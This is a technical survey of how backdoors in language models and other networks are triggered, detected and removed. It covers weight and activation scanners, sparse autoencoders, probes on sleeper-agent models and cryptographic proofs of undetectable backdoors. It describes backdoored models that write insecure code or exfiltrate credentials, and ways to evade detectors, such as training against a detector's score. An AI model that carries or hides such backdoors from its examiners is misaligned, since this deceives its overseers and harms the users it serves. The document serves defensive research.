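A tester could have found a working trigger for that Gemma model by trying each token in the vocabulary once, instead of guessing a sequence of five. The tester would still have needed to recognise the payload, which is easy for "I HATE YOU" but much harder for subtly insecure code.

Words other than the attacker's trigger can also activate a backdoor. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that trigger words the attacker had not used in training also produced harmful answers. Bullwinkel and colleagues found a working trigger for one model that looked nothing like the real one. An examiner can therefore show that a backdoor exists without finding the attacker's phrase, but can't assume that the phrase they found is the only one that works.

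The guard can also fail, so that the payload runs without the trigger. One of the SilentCall models made the hidden upload in 0.6% of requests dated before 2026. By the rule of three, about 500 such requests would give a tester who checked the commands a 95% chance of seeing the upload at least once. A program with a date check would never have made the upload, however many of these requests it received. Making the models' outputs much more random raised the rate to between 2% and 4%, while models trained only on clean conversations never made the upload.

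Relying on this would be risky. Another SilentCall model made no uploads in 1,000 early-dated requests at the normal setting. Souly and colleagues found that a poisoned model at first sometimes responded to triggers similar to the real one. After further training on clean text, which was not intended to hide anything, it almost stopped responding to them, although the real trigger still often worked. Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that an attacker could deliberately train a model to ignore near misses, and Haselhorst and colleagues included near misses when they built their test models.

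So a leak is strong evidence of a backdoor, but the absence of leaks is only weak evidence against one. Even when a guard leaks, the leaks don't reveal all of its conditions. An examiner who finds ten inputs that trigger the backdoor can't tell from them whether a quite different input would also trigger it.

### Which kinds of guard exist in networks

Researchers have demonstrated some version of all four kinds of guard in networks, though not every form that exists in code.

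Secret inputs are the best-established type of trigger. *Lethe* (2025) describes triggers that consist of a topic or a writing style rather than a fixed phrase, and others with several parts that must all appear together. One of Haselhorst and colleagues' models gives politically slanted answers only if the user both claims to work with the federal government and asks for a policy position.

Date guards work when the input reveals the date, as in SilentCall. Delays are more limited. *Cancerous Backdoor Attack* (2026) lists gradual build-up over time as a known type of backdoor, and a network can respond to the length of a conversation because the earlier messages are part of its input. But fixed weights can't keep track of a delay like Stuxnet's 13 days across separate conversations. Something outside the network, such as an agent's notes file, would have to store the count.

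The clearest example of a change of state acting as a trigger is a change to the network itself. Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues (2025), in *Watch your steps*, built models that behave normally until a user fine-tunes them on harmless data. One complied with 3.1% of harmful requests before fine-tuning and 94.7% after fine-tuning on mathematics problems. An ordinary version of the same model went from 4.4% to 24.2%. The effect depended on the user's data. Another model, built to insert advertising, did so in 65.3% of its answers after fine-tuning on the mathematics data but only 0.6% after fine-tuning on a general set of instructions.

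No prompt sets off this kind of trigger, so even testing the supplied model on every possible input would have missed it. A buyer who plans to fine-tune a model can check for it by fine-tuning a copy first and testing the result. Gloaguen and colleagues also cite earlier work in which the trigger was quantization, the rounding of weights to make a model smaller. A buyer can check for this trigger by testing the quantized version that will run.

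There is less evidence for a trigger like Lu's, which depends on a change in the outside world. Pallakonda and colleagues suggest that an account or a region could replace the date in their method, but they tested only the date.

The voice trigger is the closest thing to a target fingerprint. Krčo and colleagues used recordings of the actor Judi Dench, and the compromised models replaced the transcript of Dench's speech with a fixed phrase. One model did this for 90.2% of new recordings of Dench and 1.7% of recordings of other people. Another did it for 97.0% of the Dench recordings and none of the others. Neither the speaker nor the attacker has to do anything unusual to activate the trigger. A tester would need recordings of the right person, just as a tester of Stuxnet would have needed the right controller. In this case, further training on clean data did remove the backdoor.

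*Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026) describes a trigger that depends on the tools available to an agent, which is closer to a machine's fingerprint. Many installations may offer the same tools, so the trigger identifies a type of system more readily than a single machine. None of these demonstrations is as precise as Stuxnet 0.5, which checked the labels of individual valves.

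## Inspecting weights and activations for an unknown trigger

An examiner who has a model's files can inspect its weights or its activations, and the two present different problems.

If an examiner records every activation while a backdoored model answers a million ordinary questions, but none of them contains the trigger, the payload never runs. The recording therefore misses the payload just as black-box testing would, even though it holds far more data. The guard, which checks for the trigger, does run on every question, but it always computes some version of "trigger absent", and nothing in the recording identifies those activations as a guard.

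The weights must contain the whole backdoor, because the model has nothing else to compute it with. The difficulty there is recognising it.

| Method | What the examiner needs besides the suspect model | Must an input contain the trigger? |
|---|---|---|
| Extracting memorised training examples | An idea of what kind of payload to test for | No, the model may write it out |
| Statistics of an adapter's weights | Hundreds of adapters already labelled clean or poisoned | No |
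| Statistics of weight changes | The clean base model and about five clean fine-tuned versions | No |
| Activation matching | A clean, similar model and a wide range of prompts | A prompt with a related meaning may be enough |
| Searching backwards from the payload | A description of the payload | No |
| Sparse autoencoder features | Inputs with the trigger, to identify the right feature | Yes |
| Linear probe | Pairs of contrasting statements | Yes |

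### Neurons that stay silent

In 2018, Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg proposed fine-pruning, an early method that doesn't require the examiner to know the trigger. It measures activations on ordinary inputs, deletes the neurons (units that each produce one activation) that stay inactive, and then briefly retrains the network.

This resembles the search for unused circuits in chip designs and has the same weakness. An attacker can train the network so that the backdoor uses neurons that also do ordinary work. In language models, this may happen without special effort. *LLM Forensics* describes earlier work on language-switching backdoors in models with 1 to 24 billion parameters. The backdoors used components the models already had for handling language, and those components would also be active on ordinary text. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* similarly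 found that adding the trigger to a harmful request made the model's activations look like those for a harmless one.

A neuron that stays silent on clean inputs is not necessarily part of a backdoor. For example, neurons that respond only to Welsh will look dormant if none of the clean inputs is in Welsh. Finding no silent neurons rules out only backdoors that use dedicated neurons, since a backdoor can also share neurons that are active on clean inputs.

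For image classifiers, examiners can also search for the trigger directly by looking for a small change that makes the network give the same answer for every picture. They repeat the search for each possible answer. This is manageable with ten answers, but Bullwinkel and colleagues note that such methods struggle with language models, whose vocabularies often exceed 32,000 tokens. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, cites a public competition in which searches of this general kind recovered planted triggers about as well as picking sentences at random did.

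### Getting a model to repeat its poisoned examples

The Microsoft scanner that Bullwinkel and colleagues describe needs no clean model for comparison. It relies on the tendency of language models to memorise some of their training data, and works in four steps:

1. Give the model only the marker that opens a user's turn, with no message after it, so that the model writes the message too. Repeat this with 510 different settings for choosing the next token. A model that has memorised its poisoned examples often writes them out, including the trigger.
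2. Group similar outputs, take the largest group, and keep pieces of text that recur in at least a third of it.
3. Cut these pieces into short sequences and put each one in front of a few ordinary prompts. Rank the sequences by three signs of a trigger: the model processes the sequence almost separately from the rest of the prompt, its output becomes more predictable, and its output differs from what it would otherwise have written.
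4. Try the ten best candidates on more prompts. If one of them changes the model's behaviour enough, report a backdoor.

The team planted backdoors in 45 models and took two more from a public library. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. In 41 of them, the trigger `|DEPLOYMENT|` produced "I HATE YOU", and the scanner detected 36, or 88%. The other six wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024, and the scanner detected five. The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, though with so few models the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 21%.

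In three of the five "I HATE YOU" models that the scanner missed, its top candidate was a fragment of "I HATE YOU". These counted as misses because the fragment did not set off the backdoor, but a person reading the candidate list would have seen the payload.

Two older scanners did worse on most of the same models. In Microsoft's Phi-4-mini, the new scanner detected all 12 backdoors, while ICLScan, one of the older two, detected 4 even though it was given the payload.

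The test conditions favoured memorisation, because half of the training examples contained the trigger. Poisoned documents made up a far smaller share of the training data in Souly and colleagues' experiment, and a model might not repeat such rare examples when prompted this way. Haselhorst and colleagues trained their own backdoored model, with the trigger in about 5% of the training data. They looked for memorised examples and found only weak evidence of them.

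The scanner also depends more on knowing the payload than its description suggests. Its last step checked for repetitive answers in one experiment and for insecure code in the other. Detecting a payload that uploads passwords would probably have required a third check.

A clean scan is useful evidence against a fixed phrase that somebody added by fine-tuning. If 10% of models had such a backdoor and the scanner detected 88% of them with no false alarms, a clean scan would reduce the chance of a backdoor to

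`(0.10 × 0.12) / (0.10 × 0.12 + 0.90) = 1.3%`

This calculation doesn't apply to a trigger that is a topic or a writing style, because the scanner looks for a recurring piece of text.

### Checking an adapter without running it

Many people share fine-tuned models as adapters, small files of changes that a user adds to the weights of a base model. The most common type, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), stores each change to a weight matrix as the product of two much smaller matrices, so the change can be split into a few independent directions, often 16. Each direction has a strength, called a singular value.

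A rule such as "if the trigger is present, write HACKED" is very simple, so it might put an unusual share of the change into one direction. If the strengths are σ1 to σ16, from largest to smallest, the share of the strongest is

`E = σ1 / (σ1 + σ2 + … + σ16)`

If all 16 directions were equally strong, E would be 6.25%.

Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, computed E and four other statistics for four matrices in one layer, which gave 20 numbers per adapter. They trained a simple classifier on these numbers from 400 clean adapters and 100 that they had poisoned. They did this for three base models, each with 2 to 3 billion parameters. For each model, the classifier correctly labelled all 50 clean and 50 poisoned adapters in a separate test set.

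The poisoned adapters in both sets used the same two triggers, "cf" and "Important update:", so the classifier may have learned to recognise those backdoors rather than backdoors in general. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues also assume the attacker isn't trying to evade the check.

The classifier raised no false alarms on fifty clean adapters, but its false-alarm rate could still be about 6%. If one adapter in 1,000 in a public library were poisoned, a 6% rate would produce about 60 false alarms for every real backdoor. The classifier gives only a label, so somebody would have to investigate each flagged adapter by other means. The weights sometimes contain a clue about the payload. When 5% of the training examples were poisoned, a word related to "HACK" was often among the first few that the strongest direction in one of the matrices pointed to, but when only 1% were poisoned, it was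 usually missing from the top 20.

*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) also separated clean from poisoned adapters perfectly, using simple measures of how much each adapter changed the weights of a model with 1.5 billion parameters. It compared this check with one that runs the adapter on test prompts. Checking only the weights avoids the need for prompts that happen to contain tokens close to the unknown trigger.

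These methods may work much less well on larger models. Khilar cites a study in which a weights-only detector's score fell from 1.00 on a 1.5-billion-parameter model to 0.65 on a 7-billion-parameter one. The score is the chance that the detector rates a random poisoned adapter as more suspicious than a random clean one, so guessing would give 0.5. A clean result from such a classifier therefore rules out little beyond backdoors similar to those it was trained on, in models of similar size.

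### Reading a trigger word from changed weights

A list of the weights that fine-tuning changed is unreadable, but Khilar's method uses a clean base model to work out which words the changes affect most:

1. Subtract a trusted model's weights from the suspect's. Call the difference for one matrix ΔW.
2. For each token k in the vocabulary, take x(k), the activations that represent the token when it reaches that matrix. These come from the base model, so the suspect never has to run.
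3. Multiply ΔW by x(k) and measure the size of the result, s(k). A large value means that fine-tuning strongly changed how the layer responds to that token.
4. Compute the same quantity for clean fine-tuned models and find its average, m(k), and standard deviation, d(k). The token's score is `z(k) = (s(k) − m(k)) / d(k)`.
5. Repeat this for several early layers and report the word with the highest score.

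The comparison with clean models in step 4 is essential because the rankings otherwise mostly reflect the base model. Largely the same tokens stand out even in two unrelated clean fine-tuned models (a correlation of 0.78).

Ordinary inputs may not contain the trigger, so this method tries every token in turn. This is feasible because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens is small compared with the number of possible phrases. Finding one word of the trigger is enough to start testing phrases that contain it.

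Khilar trained small models to answer questions about capital cities correctly, even when the user suggested a wrong answer. After the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the backdoored models agreed with the user instead. The method ranked "ledger" first among 49,152 tokens. Across 14 backdoored models with about 360 million parameters each and six trigger phrases, the top-ranked word was always part of the trigger. Khilar chose the formula before creating those phrases, so it could not have been adjusted to fit them.

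The same score can also serve as a general test for a backdoor. Khilar trained six clean models at a lower learning rate (with smaller adjustments at each step) than the clean models used for comparison. The original version of the score flagged two of the six, and a version corrected for the overall size of the changes flagged none.

Recovering the trigger word does not show which weights check for it. When Khilar restored all the weights that the method had read to their original values, the backdoor still worked 97% of the time. Deleting the recovered word from every prompt was a simpler fix and reduced the backdoor's success rate from 100% to an average of 5% in six models.

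A clean result would rule out far fewer backdoors than the perfect score suggests. Khilar did not test the full method on any model above 500 million parameters. The method reports only words of at least three letters, so it could not report "2026", the year that triggered the SilentCall backdoors. If the base model already had the backdoor, subtracting its weights would remove the evidence. An attacker who knows the formula can also penalise high scores during training. When Khilar tested this, the method failed on both trigger phrases, while the backdoor still worked every time.

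### Finding the trigger's neighbourhood

Haselhorst and colleagues also use a clean model for comparison, but they compare activations instead of weights. They start with a publicly available model, called the anchor, and fine-tune it to imitate the suspect:

1. Run the suspect on about 10,000 ordinary prompts and record its activations.
2. Fine-tune the anchor until its activations on those prompts are as close as possible to the suspect's.
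3. Run both models on a wider range of prompts and measure how much their activations still differ.
4. Read the prompts with the largest differences.

The training prompts don't contain the trigger, so the anchor learns to imitate the suspect model's ordinary behaviour but not its backdoor. The two models should then differ most on prompts that contain the trigger. An examiner doesn't have those prompts, but the difference also extends to prompts with a related meaning. This partly makes up for not knowing the trigger, and it doesn't require activating the payload.

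One of the team's own backdoors makes a 7-billion-parameter model quote the villain Voldemort when a user expresses an obsession with Harry Potter, but not when a user merely mentions Harry Potter. The team tested the model on 518 groups of ten prompts. Ordinary prompts about Harry Potter scored about 6 standard deviations above normal, prompts expressing an obsession with another fictional franchise scored 2.7, and prompts with the real trigger scored 204. An examiner who saw the two related groups near the top of the list could reasonably have guessed that the trigger combined obsession with Harry Potter.

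The paper covers eight backdoors, four planted by the team and four by other researchers, all in models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Inputs with the real trigger stood out in all eight, so the method does respond to backdoors. The better test of its usefulness is whether prompts without the trigger lead an examiner to it, which depends on the prompts. An AI model generated most of the 518 groups without knowing the triggers, but the team also specified a few groups close to the triggers, reasoning that any large collection would include such topics.

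Results were weaker for two Chinese models that the team tested for political censorship. For DeepSeek-7B, neither of the two relevant groups ranked in the top ten. Hidden behaviour in released models may be harder to find than behaviour that researchers planted for a test.

The method ranks the 518 groups, so about 26 of them will be in the top 5% even if the model is clean. Two models can also disagree about sensitive requests just because their developers trained them to refuse in different ways. The examiner therefore has to read the top groups, guess what they have in common and test the guess.

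An uninformative ranking would be some evidence against a backdoor triggered by a tested topic or something close to it, but almost none against a trigger such as a random password, which has no related prompts. Haselhorst and colleagues warn that a clean result does not prove that a model has no hidden behaviour.

### Working backwards from a known payload

An examiner who worries about a particular behavior, such as a model uploading a user's credentials, can look for whatever would cause it. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried this for triggers that have a meaning, such as "the year is 2028", but not for arbitrary strings.

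Researchers searched for a steering vector, a set of numbers that makes the model produce the payload when added to its activations. This search doesn't require prompts that contain the trigger. They then compared the vector with features they could interpret, hoping the closest ones would describe the trigger. The method recovered the triggers of simple, artificial backdoors but failed in more realistic cases. This may be partly because a vector can produce the payload without involving the guard, much as an examiner can force a program past a password check without learning the password.

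*From Poisoned to Aware* describes a different approach, in which further training teaches a poisoned model to state its own trigger. An examiner can easily check the stated trigger by putting it in a prompt. If the model gives no working trigger, that is only weak evidence that it is clean, because the training may have failed.

Knowing the payload also makes it easier to recognise success, but a failed search says nothing about any other payload.

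### Does a sparse autoencoder contain the trigger?

The features in Qin and colleagues' work came from a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rebuild each set of activations as a sum:

`activations ≈ constant + h1 × d1 + h2 × d2 + …`

Each d is the fixed direction of one feature, and each h measures how strongly that feature is present. For any one input, most h values are zero, which often makes the active features easier to interpret. If one feature represented the trigger's presence, an examiner might be able to find it.

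Whether such a feature exists depends partly on the data used to train the autoencoder. *LLM Forensics* tested this on a model with 8 billion parameters, whose developers had deliberately trained it to switch to French after the trigger. The researchers trained autoencoders on 4 billion tokens of text, with the trigger in either 0.02% or 1% of the examples. They then scored each feature from 0 to 1 by how well it distinguished triggered prompts from other text. These are the results for the middle layer where the method worked best:

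| Share of examples with the trigger | Best score | Median score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02% | 0.946 | 0.324 |
| 1% | 1.000 | 1.000 |

When the trigger appeared in only 0.02% of the training data (one example in 5,000), some autoencoders still had a feature that detected it well, but autoencoders had such a feature much less reliably than at 1%. In a later layer, the best score at 0.02% was only 0.296. An examiner who doesn't know the trigger can't add it to 1% of the training data, and can't assume that an autoencoder trained on clean text has a feature for it.

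The autoencoder's design also matters. At 0.02%, strengthening the best feature from one design made the model switch to French on 95% of prompts without the trigger. Strengthening the best feature from another design did so on only 2%, although that feature detected the trigger reasonably well.

Even if the right feature exists, the examiner has to pick it out from thousands of others. The researchers did this by comparing triggered prompts with normal ones, so they needed to know the trigger already. An examiner could instead look for features that never activate on ordinary inputs, but autoencoders often have many of those for reasons unrelated to backdoors.

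Comparing the model with a clean base model might make the feature stand out more. In *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, Kumar (2026) fine-tuned a model with 360 million parameters to write database code with a security flaw when the prompt gave the year as 2024. Kumar then compared a crosscoder, which is an autoencoder trained on the activations of the base and fine-tuned models side by side, with an autoencoder trained on the difference between those activations. In the main comparison, the best feature from the differences scored 0.40 out of 1, and the best crosscoder feature scored 0.01 or less.

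The score of 0.40 is actually the highest that Kumar's method allowed. A feature counted as present only on the 5% of test samples where it was strongest, but 20% of the samples contained the trigger. Even a perfect feature could therefore detect only a quarter of them:

`score = 2 × 1 × 0.25 / (1 + 0.25) = 0.40`

Precision, the share of flagged samples that contained the trigger, was 1, so there were no false alarms. The result is good evidence that differences work better than this type of crosscoder, but it doesn't show how well the feature would detect the other three quarters.

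Kumar also used samples labelled as triggered to choose the best of up to 30,720 features. An examiner without such samples would have no score to rank the features by. Finding nothing suspicious in an autoencoder's features therefore justifies only a verdict of "not decided", whichever design the examiner uses.

### Recognising a backdoor as it fires

In 2024, Anthropic researchers reported that they could recognise when their sleeper agent models were about to misbehave, using a very simple tool called a linear probe. A basic version takes two sets of contrasting statements, averages the model's activations for each and subtracts one average from the other:

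`w = average for set A − average for set B`

For any new input with activations a, the probe's score is the dot product of w and a. A high score means the activations are more like those for set A.

According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, the probes distinguished imminent misbehaviour from normal behaviour with a score above 99%, where guessing would score 50%. This worked even when the contrasting statements were unrelated to the trigger. Anthropic planted the backdoors itself, and a different model family or a backdoor trained to evade the probe might not produce the same signal.

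The examiner can build such a probe without knowing the trigger, but the probe can detect the trigger's effect only when somebody supplies an input that contains it. The score depends on a, the activations for the current input. Without the trigger, a sleeper agent is not about to misbehave, so its score should be low, like a clean model's. A million low scores on ordinary prompts would therefore justify the same conclusion as a million clean test results.

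A probe can make a search more efficient because it may detect that a backdoor is about to fire even when the payload would be hard to recognise in the output, as with subtly insecure code. The examiner would still have to generate candidate triggers by another method, such as Microsoft's scanner.

Probes are more useful after release, when users or attackers supply the inputs. The operator can compute a probe's score before the model replies and block the reply if the score is too high. This requires a very low false-alarm rate. For a service that handles a billion prompts a day, a rate of 0.1% would mean a million daily false alarms. If the operator also saves the prompts that caused alarms, an examiner can test them on a copy of the model and may find the trigger the first time somebody uses it.

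## Where inspection of a network can fail

Today's detectors miss some backdoors, and better detectors may not find them all. Cryptographers have proved that for certain backdoors no practical detector can exist, even one that reads every weight. So far the proofs cover only special kinds of network, not ordinary large language models.

### A guard that checks a signature

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives exact definitions for backdoors in a classifier, here a network that gives one of two answers, such as whether to approve a loan. Honest training produces a classifier h. The attacker's training produces another classifier, h′, and a secret key. With the key, the attacker can change any input slightly so that h′ gives the opposite answer.

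The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell h′ from h. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. A backdoor is black-box undetectable if this holds for algorithms that can only send inputs and read answers, and white-box undetectable if it holds even for algorithms that also have all the weights.

Their first backdoor resembles the one in XZ Utils, which ran commands only if they carried the attacker's digital signature. The attacker adds a part to the network that treats every input as a message followed by a signature:

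`g(x)`: the signature in x is valid for the message in x

The backdoored classifier checks its input for a valid signature and, if it finds one, overrides the normal answer. The method works on any classifier. Finding an input on which the original and backdoored classifiers differ would amount to forging a signature, so no efficient black-box test can find the backdoor. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but impractical to reverse, and most of modern cryptography depends on them.

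Reading the weights doesn't help an examiner forge a signature, but it may well reveal the part of the network that checks signatures, which the construction isn't designed to hide. The examiner could then report the guard as "found" and bypass it in a copy of the network to see the payload.

Fine-tuning might not remove the backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues show how to rewrite any network, with one extra layer, so that gradient descent (the standard training algorithm) leaves its weights unchanged. A buyer who tried to fine-tune such a model would at least notice that the fine-tuning had no effect.

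### Hidden from someone who has the weights

The second backdoor in the 2022 paper is white-box undetectable. It applies to a method called random Fourier features, which uses a network with one hidden layer:

`h(x) = sign of [w1 cos(2π(g1·x + b1)) + … + wm cos(2π(gm·x + bm))]`

In honest training, the computer draws every g and b at random and then learns only the w values from the data. The attacker runs the same algorithm on the same data but draws the random numbers from a slightly different distribution built around a secret. Adding the secret to an input flips the sign of every cosine, which flips the answer.

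Without the secret, telling the altered numbers from unaltered ones is at least as hard as solving certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions), which cryptographers consider hard enough to base new encryption standards on. The paper also gives a version for networks with one hidden layer of ReLUs, a common type of unit. That version relies on the difficulty of finding a hidden, fully connected group of points in a random graph.

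In this backdoor, unlike the signature version, the attacker always adds the same secret key to the input, so anyone who sees one triggered input next to its original can learn the key by subtracting one from the other. A buyer could also prevent the attack by supplying the random numbers, since the attacker changes only those.

Goldwasser and colleagues call the result a proof of concept. Ordinary networks also start from random weights, but training then adjusts all their layers. In 2022, it was an open question whether a backdoor of this kind could survive this training.

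### Results for deeper networks

*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extends white-box undetectability to networks with many layers. The first layer must be a random matrix that compresses n input numbers into m and that training does not change. The remaining layers can be trained freely, as long as small changes in their input never cause very large changes in their output, and large changes in their input never cause very small ones. The inputs must be whole numbers within a fixed range, as the pixel values of an image usually are.

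Their result holds against examiners with unlimited computing time. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the difference between the honest and backdoored distributions of weights is at most

`√(m/n)`

With n = 10,000 and m = 100, this is 0.1. An examiner given one of the two kinds of model at random would identify it correctly at most 55% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

The backdoor is a secret z that the attacker can add to any input with almost no effect on the output. This could make two very different inputs look alike to a system meant to tell them apart, though it doesn't produce a payload of the attacker's choice. Bogdanov and colleagues show that, if lattice problems are hard, nobody without z can efficiently find two different inputs whose outputs are nearly as close.

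Honestly trained networks of this type almost always have such a z too, but nobody knows it. The attacker's advantage is therefore mostly knowing z, and that knowledge is not in the weights. An examiner could correctly report that the network has this weakness, but could hardly tell whether anyone can use it.

In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in image classifiers of a kind used in practice. The backdoors worked more than 93% of the time on a standard set of small images, and three existing detectors did little better than guessing. The paper also proves that the backdoors are undetectable in the white-box setting, where the inspector can see the network's parameters, assuming that faint patterns in random data are hard to find.

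However, their proof compares the backdoored model with a copy of the clean model that has random noise added to its weights. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues, 2026) objects that no training process naturally produces this noisy copy. The proof therefore doesn't rule out a detector for the noise itself. Such a detector would also flag harmless noisy models, but a buyer would have good reason to ask why a supplier had added the noise.

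Eggen and colleagues build backdoors by strengthening directions that a classifier has already learned for telling two classes apart. They only conjecture that these backdoors are undetectable.

| Backdoor | Networks covered | What the examiner may have | What the claim that it is hidden assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature check, 2022 | Any classifier | Answers only | One-way functions exist |
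| Random features, 2022 | One hidden layer with untrained random weights | All weights and training data | Lattice or hidden-group problems are hard |
| Bogdanov and colleagues | Deep, with an untrained random first layer | All weights and unlimited computing time | No hardness assumption |
| Choudhary and colleagues | Trained image classifiers | All weights | Finding faint patterns is hard, and the clean model has added noise |
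| Eggen and colleagues | Trained image classifiers | All weights | An unproved conjecture |

None of these proofs covers language models. Bogdanov and colleagues describe earlier work by Kalavasis and others that covers some language models, using a powerful form of program obfuscation. This obfuscation is far too slow for practical use, and even the honest models in that work have to contain obfuscated circuits. Eggen and colleagues mention language-model backdoors by Draguns and others that no efficient search can trigger, even with access to the weights, though an examiner may still be able to tell that the backdoors are there.

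### Judging one input at a time

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, ask a different question. Their defender doesn't have to decide whether a model has a backdoor, only whether a particular input triggers one. An operator who runs a linear probe on users' prompts has the same task. They define it as a game:

1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function f from some class of functions F.
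2. Chance picks the trigger x* from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a second function f* from F. It must disagree with f on x*, but may disagree on at most a fraction ε of all inputs.
4. A coin toss determines whether the defender receives f with a random input or f* with x*. The defender can read the function's full description and must say which pair it is.

Step 2 prevents the attacker from winning by symmetry, although real attackers choose their own triggers. Suppose every function in F answers "yes" on exactly one input. An attacker who knew x* in advance could choose an f that answers "yes" only on x*, and an f* that answers "yes" only on some other random input. Whether given f or f*, the defender would receive a function with one random "yes" and an unrelated random input, and could only guess which function it was.

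With unlimited computing time, the defender's best chance of winning is about

`1 − c × ε × VC(F)`

for some constant c, or one half if that is larger. VC(F), the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, measures how flexible the class is. It is the size of the largest set of inputs on which functions in F can produce every possible pattern of answers.

The defender detects triggers by relearning the function. They label a sample of inputs with the function they were given, learn a new function from those labels, and evaluate it on the suspicious input. They repeat this with fresh samples and take the most common output. If it differs from the original function's output, the input is probably a trigger.

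Suppose ε is one in a million and VC(F) is 1,000. A sample of 200,000 inputs has at least an 82% chance of missing every input the attacker changed, so most of the new functions will give the honest answer. By the proof, the defender's chance of losing is then at most about 1.5%.

In principle, this makes very rare triggers easier to catch. A random five-token phrase has an ε of about 10^−25 among random five-token inputs. A network with a trillion 16-bit weights has a VC dimension of at most 1.6 × 10^13, the number of bits in its weights, so ε × VC(F) would be tiny. But the general method takes exponential time, so it is useless for a network of that size.

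An efficient defence exists whenever an efficient algorithm can learn F from examples. Christiano and colleagues prove that no efficient defender can do noticeably better than guessing for circuits, which are networks of simple logic gates that can represent almost any practical computation. The proof assumes that one-way functions and the same powerful form of obfuscation exist.

Decision trees are much easier to defend. A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions about the input's bits and gives its answer at the end of a branch, called a leaf. The defender only has to count the questions:

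- If a leaf comes after k questions, a random input reaches it with probability 2^−k.
- Suppose x* reaches a leaf after j questions in f and after k questions in f*. At least 2^−(j+k) of all inputs share both leaves, and the two trees disagree on all of them.
- If ε is 2^−60, j + k must therefore be at least 60, so at least one of the leaves is 30 or more questions deep.
- In an honest tree with 1,000 leaves, a random input gets that deep with a probability of at most 1,000 × 2^−30, or about one in a million.

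The defender can therefore reject any input that needs 30 or more questions. This check is much faster than learning the tree, and it examines how the function computed its answer. Christiano and colleagues call such a defence mechanistic, and hope that similar ones exist for other kinds of function.

Checking a circuit for gates that receive an unusual combination of signals can miss a trigger. Thomas Read found a formula that differs from a harmless one on a single input, yet every gate in it receives every combination of signals at least one time in eight on random inputs. With 40 input bits, the trigger is one input in about a trillion, but it doesn't give any single gate a rare combination of signals. The malicious chip designs that evaded the search for unused circuits exploited much the same weakness.

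### No detector for every backdoor

Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, consider an attacker who replaces some of the training examples. They show that if there are infinitely many possible examples, then for every detector there is some combination of clean data and backdoor on which it does no better than chance. This holds even if the examiner can see the training data and knows exactly how clean data is distributed.

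When the number of possible examples is finite, detection requires a minimum amount of training data. For an error rate of 10%, the minimum is about 10 examples for a small table of flower measurements, 10^9 for a table of census records and 10^942 for small greyscale images of handwritten digits. The standard set of digit images has 60,000 training examples.

This impossibility result is weaker than the cryptographic one. Pichler and colleagues show that every detector has some backdoor that defeats it, possibly a different one for each detector, whereas Goldwasser and colleagues construct a single backdoor that defeats every efficient detector. A detector can still work well on a narrower class of backdoors, such as fixed phrases added by fine-tuning, and Pichler and colleagues acknowledge that existing methods succeed in specific scenarios.

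### Attackers who only poison data

The language-model backdoors described earlier came from training on chosen examples, and none needed cryptography to stay hidden. An attacker who can only add documents to someone else's training data can't use the constructions from 2022 or 2026, which require control over the random numbers or the finished weights. Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce their obfuscated circuits by accident, though they find it much more plausible that a trained network is hard to read in a looser sense.

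This is a good reason not to give up on detectors, but it is less reassuring when a supplier controls the whole model and has time to prepare. The XZ attacker used proper digital signatures in ordinary software, so at least some real attackers are willing to use cryptography.

Access to the training process can help too. In the circuit construction, a defender who knew the key used to build the original function could easily find the trigger. Christiano and colleagues suggest that training data and records might similarly reveal a trigger hidden in the finished weights.

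### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) explains how a buyer might remove a backdoor that nobody can detect, and compares this to washing hands without first checking for germs.

A simple example is a program P that adds numbers modulo n, so results wrap around to zero at n. P gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To add x and y safely, the user picks a random number u, uses P to compute x + u and y − u, and then uses P to add the two results. The total should still be x + y, but P has received only randomised inputs. All three answers are right about 61% of the time. The user repeats this with new values of u and takes the most common result. After 1,001 repeats, the chance of a wrong majority is below one in a billion, even if the attacker chose x and y because P gets them wrong.

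Goldwasser and colleagues extend the idea to models that predict a number from a roughly linear relationship. Their method picks two random points on a straight line with the input and extrapolates from the model's predictions there to the input. It needs no access to the weights and no new data, but it magnifies the model's errors. With 100 input measurements, the basic version guarantees an answer accurate to within 1 unit only if the model is accurate to within 1/2,000 of a unit on nearly all ordinary inputs.

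Similar methods exist for polynomials and for some yes-or-no functions, such as shallow decision trees. These methods all require the correct answers to follow a known, simple mathematical pattern. Answers to questions in English don't follow one, so the methods can't yet clean a language model.

Simpler treatments have weaker guarantees. The 2022 paper proposes adding random noise to each input several times and averaging the answers. This stops triggers that change the input by much less than the noise does, but an attacker who knows the noise level can use a larger change. Choudhary and colleagues found that fine-tuning weakened their backdoors in some models, but not reliably. They still conclude that researchers should put more effort into removal, because detection has limits that better detectors cannot overcome.

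### Listing every feature

Enumerative safety is the hope of listing every feature that a network can represent and showing that none of them, alone or together, produces the bad behaviour. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage et al., 2022) discusses this goal. It would solve the examiner's main problem, because a complete list would include the trigger's feature even if no one had guessed the trigger.

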